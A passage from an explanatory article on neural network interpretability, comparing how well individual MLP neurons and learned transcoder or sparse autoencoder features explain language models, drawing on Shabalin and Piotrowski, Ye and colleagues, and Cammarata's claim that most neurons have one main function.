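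These results concern sparse activity and don't show that each neuron has a single meaning. The same neuron could be among the strongest 8% for tokens about chess and for tokens about plumbing.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

If neurons were arbitrary mixtures, a transcoder should learn features that do not resemble them at all. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tests this in 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. In these models, a neuron's value is the product of two weighted sums, one of which first passes through a nonlinearity. It can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the paper treats each neuron as two features, one for each sign. It calls a transcoder feature a neuron feature if both its input and its output weights point in nearly the same direction as those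 of one neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7.

Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary, but they are active more than ten times as often as other features. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, they make up 6% to 37% of features and 58% to 83% of activations. Early layers have hardly any. The proportions also depend on how the transcoder was trained. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained their own transcoders for one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features accounted for only 13% to 25% of activations.

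They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, to see which features recurred. With about 32,000 features, 94% of the neuron features in one transcoder had a close match in the other, compared with about 9% of the rest. With a million features, only about 22,000 had a match, and about half of those were neuron features. The model's neurons are the same in every run, so features that copy them should recur. Rosetta Neurons meet a stricter standard because they recur in separately trained models. The low match rate for the other features makes it hard to treat them as parts of the model, since a second transcoder would give a largely different list.

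Further tests suggest that neuron features are also the most faithful part of a transcoder. A layer's Jacobian records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the real MLP's. Neuron features alone reached the same value, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of neuron features for a known set of arithmetic neurons lowered addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

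A comparison of whole replacement models gave a less clear result. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons, Gemma 3 4B predicted much worse than it did with a transcoder. After they fitted a linear correction to the output, the neurons gave better predictions than the transcoder, although they still reproduced the MLP's output less accurately. But the correction was trained partly to improve predictions, while transcoders are normally trained only to reproduce the MLP's output, so a transcoder with a similar correction would have been a fairer comparison.

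A transcoder may learn features that copy individual neurons even if those neurons mix several topics. It has to reproduce an MLP's output with few active features, and copying a neuron that is often strongly active is an efficient way to do so. Such a feature is typically active about a third as often as its neuron, so it copies only part of the neuron's behavior.

### Where learned features do better

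A neuron's weaker activations are often harder to interpret than its strongest ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons and transcoder features with a sort evaluation, which tests whether the examples that activate one feature can be told apart from those that activate another. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from each unit's strongest activations. When the examples came from the whole range of activity, the neurons' scores fell noticeably further than those of transcoder features. Descriptions based on the strongest examples are therefore especially risky for neurons, though they can mislead for any unit.

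Transcoders also have features for specific things that no neuron represents cleanly. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers found the neuron and the transcoder feature that best distinguished text containing the phrase from other text. On average, the chosen neuron activated more strongly on a passage with the phrase than on one without it 98.8% of the time. But in the text that activated each unit most, the transcoder feature responded to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases and the neuron in almost none. A neuron for cities, for example, would activate more strongly on "New York" than on nearly all other text, even if "Los Angeles" activated it more.

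To translate the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B used three neurons in layer 22 that each had several meanings. Some transcoder features combined two to four neurons and responded only to red. In this case, the learned features seem to separate meanings that are mixed in the model's neurons, but Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents such features.

Ye and colleagues compared neurons and learned features on a standard set of tests for autoencoders. The table shows some of their results for the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The description score measures how well a language model can use a short description of a feature to predict when it is active. Probing accuracy measures how well a simple classifier can use the features to detect properties such as sentiment. For the last column, one of the researchers looked at the ten texts that most activated each of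 50 features, without knowing where each feature came from.

| Features | Description score | Probing accuracy | Interpretable, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 0.71 | 0.83 | 14 |
| Only the ten strongest neurons per token | 0.77 | 0.77 | 18 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.85 | 15 |
| Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.85 | 27 |
| Network with random weights | 0.68 | 0.80 | not tested |

Ye and colleagues conclude that learned features have at most a small advantage. The last row weakens that conclusion. An untrained network scores almost as well as the trained neurons, so the tests barely detect the effect of training and cannot show that the two kinds of feature are equally good. The human judgements are more informative, though they come from one person and a few texts. They show little difference between neurons and the autoencoder, but nearly twice as many interpretable features in the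 transcoder. Most of the transcoder's advantage came from features for surface patterns, such as particular words or punctuation.

Ye and colleagues also found far fewer copied neurons than Shabalin and Piotrowski did. Only 5.7% of the neurons had a transcoder feature with nearly the same output direction, and 41% had none that was roughly similar. This could be because of differences in method. Ye and colleagues required a similarity above 0.9, did not treat a neuron's negative activity separately, and used a middle layer and a transcoder with fewer than two features per neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski used a threshold of 0.7 in a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, and found that the share of neurons with a matching feature rose from 78% to 93% as the transcoder grew from 32,000 to 256,000 features.

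### Whether each neuron has one main job

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) makes the boldest claim, arguing that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and can study networks directly through their neurons. The essay calls this a working hypothesis. Cammarata is a researcher at the company Goodfire, where Tigges also works. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function and 7% have two related ones, while 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity, as in Shabalin and Piotrowski's division.

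Cammarata's main example is the image neuron that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In the new reading, it detects a pointed, V-shaped outline. The neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes lower its activity, which gives this description some support. Nobody had gathered such evidence for the butterfly unit in AlexNet.

Other examples fit the idea of a single job less well. One language neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and later "do it yourself". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires related responses one after another. The combination makes sense given this history, but "do it yourself" does not contain "iy", and someone who knew only the original job would not have predicted the later one. Most neurons may well pass if related responses count as part of one job, but fewer will if a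 short description has to predict what the neuron responds to. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

The change in standards also makes progress since 2023 hard to measure. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023 and now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a sample of 500. The model is the same, so the difference must come from the tools and the criteria. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi warns that such figures are not directly comparable. Ye and colleagues' annotator could interpret 28% of neurons, but in another model and after a brief look at ten texts, so that result does not refute the 90% either.

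Neurons in newer designs, such as mixture-of-experts models, may come closer to having single meanings. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee used classifiers restricted to a few neurons and found that neurons in these models are consistently less polysemantic than those in ordinary models. The gap widened as the router used a smaller share of the experts. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's test with two-word phrases, neurons in the mixture-of-experts model Gemma 4 26B A4B responded most strongly to the right phrase in only 20.1% of cases, though in ordinary models they almost never did.

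Nanda also worries that understanding part of what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture. Even an accurate description of each neuron might not reveal what two of them do together. The vowel community shows how this could happen on a small scale, because its members can replace one another and their importance depends on which others are active.
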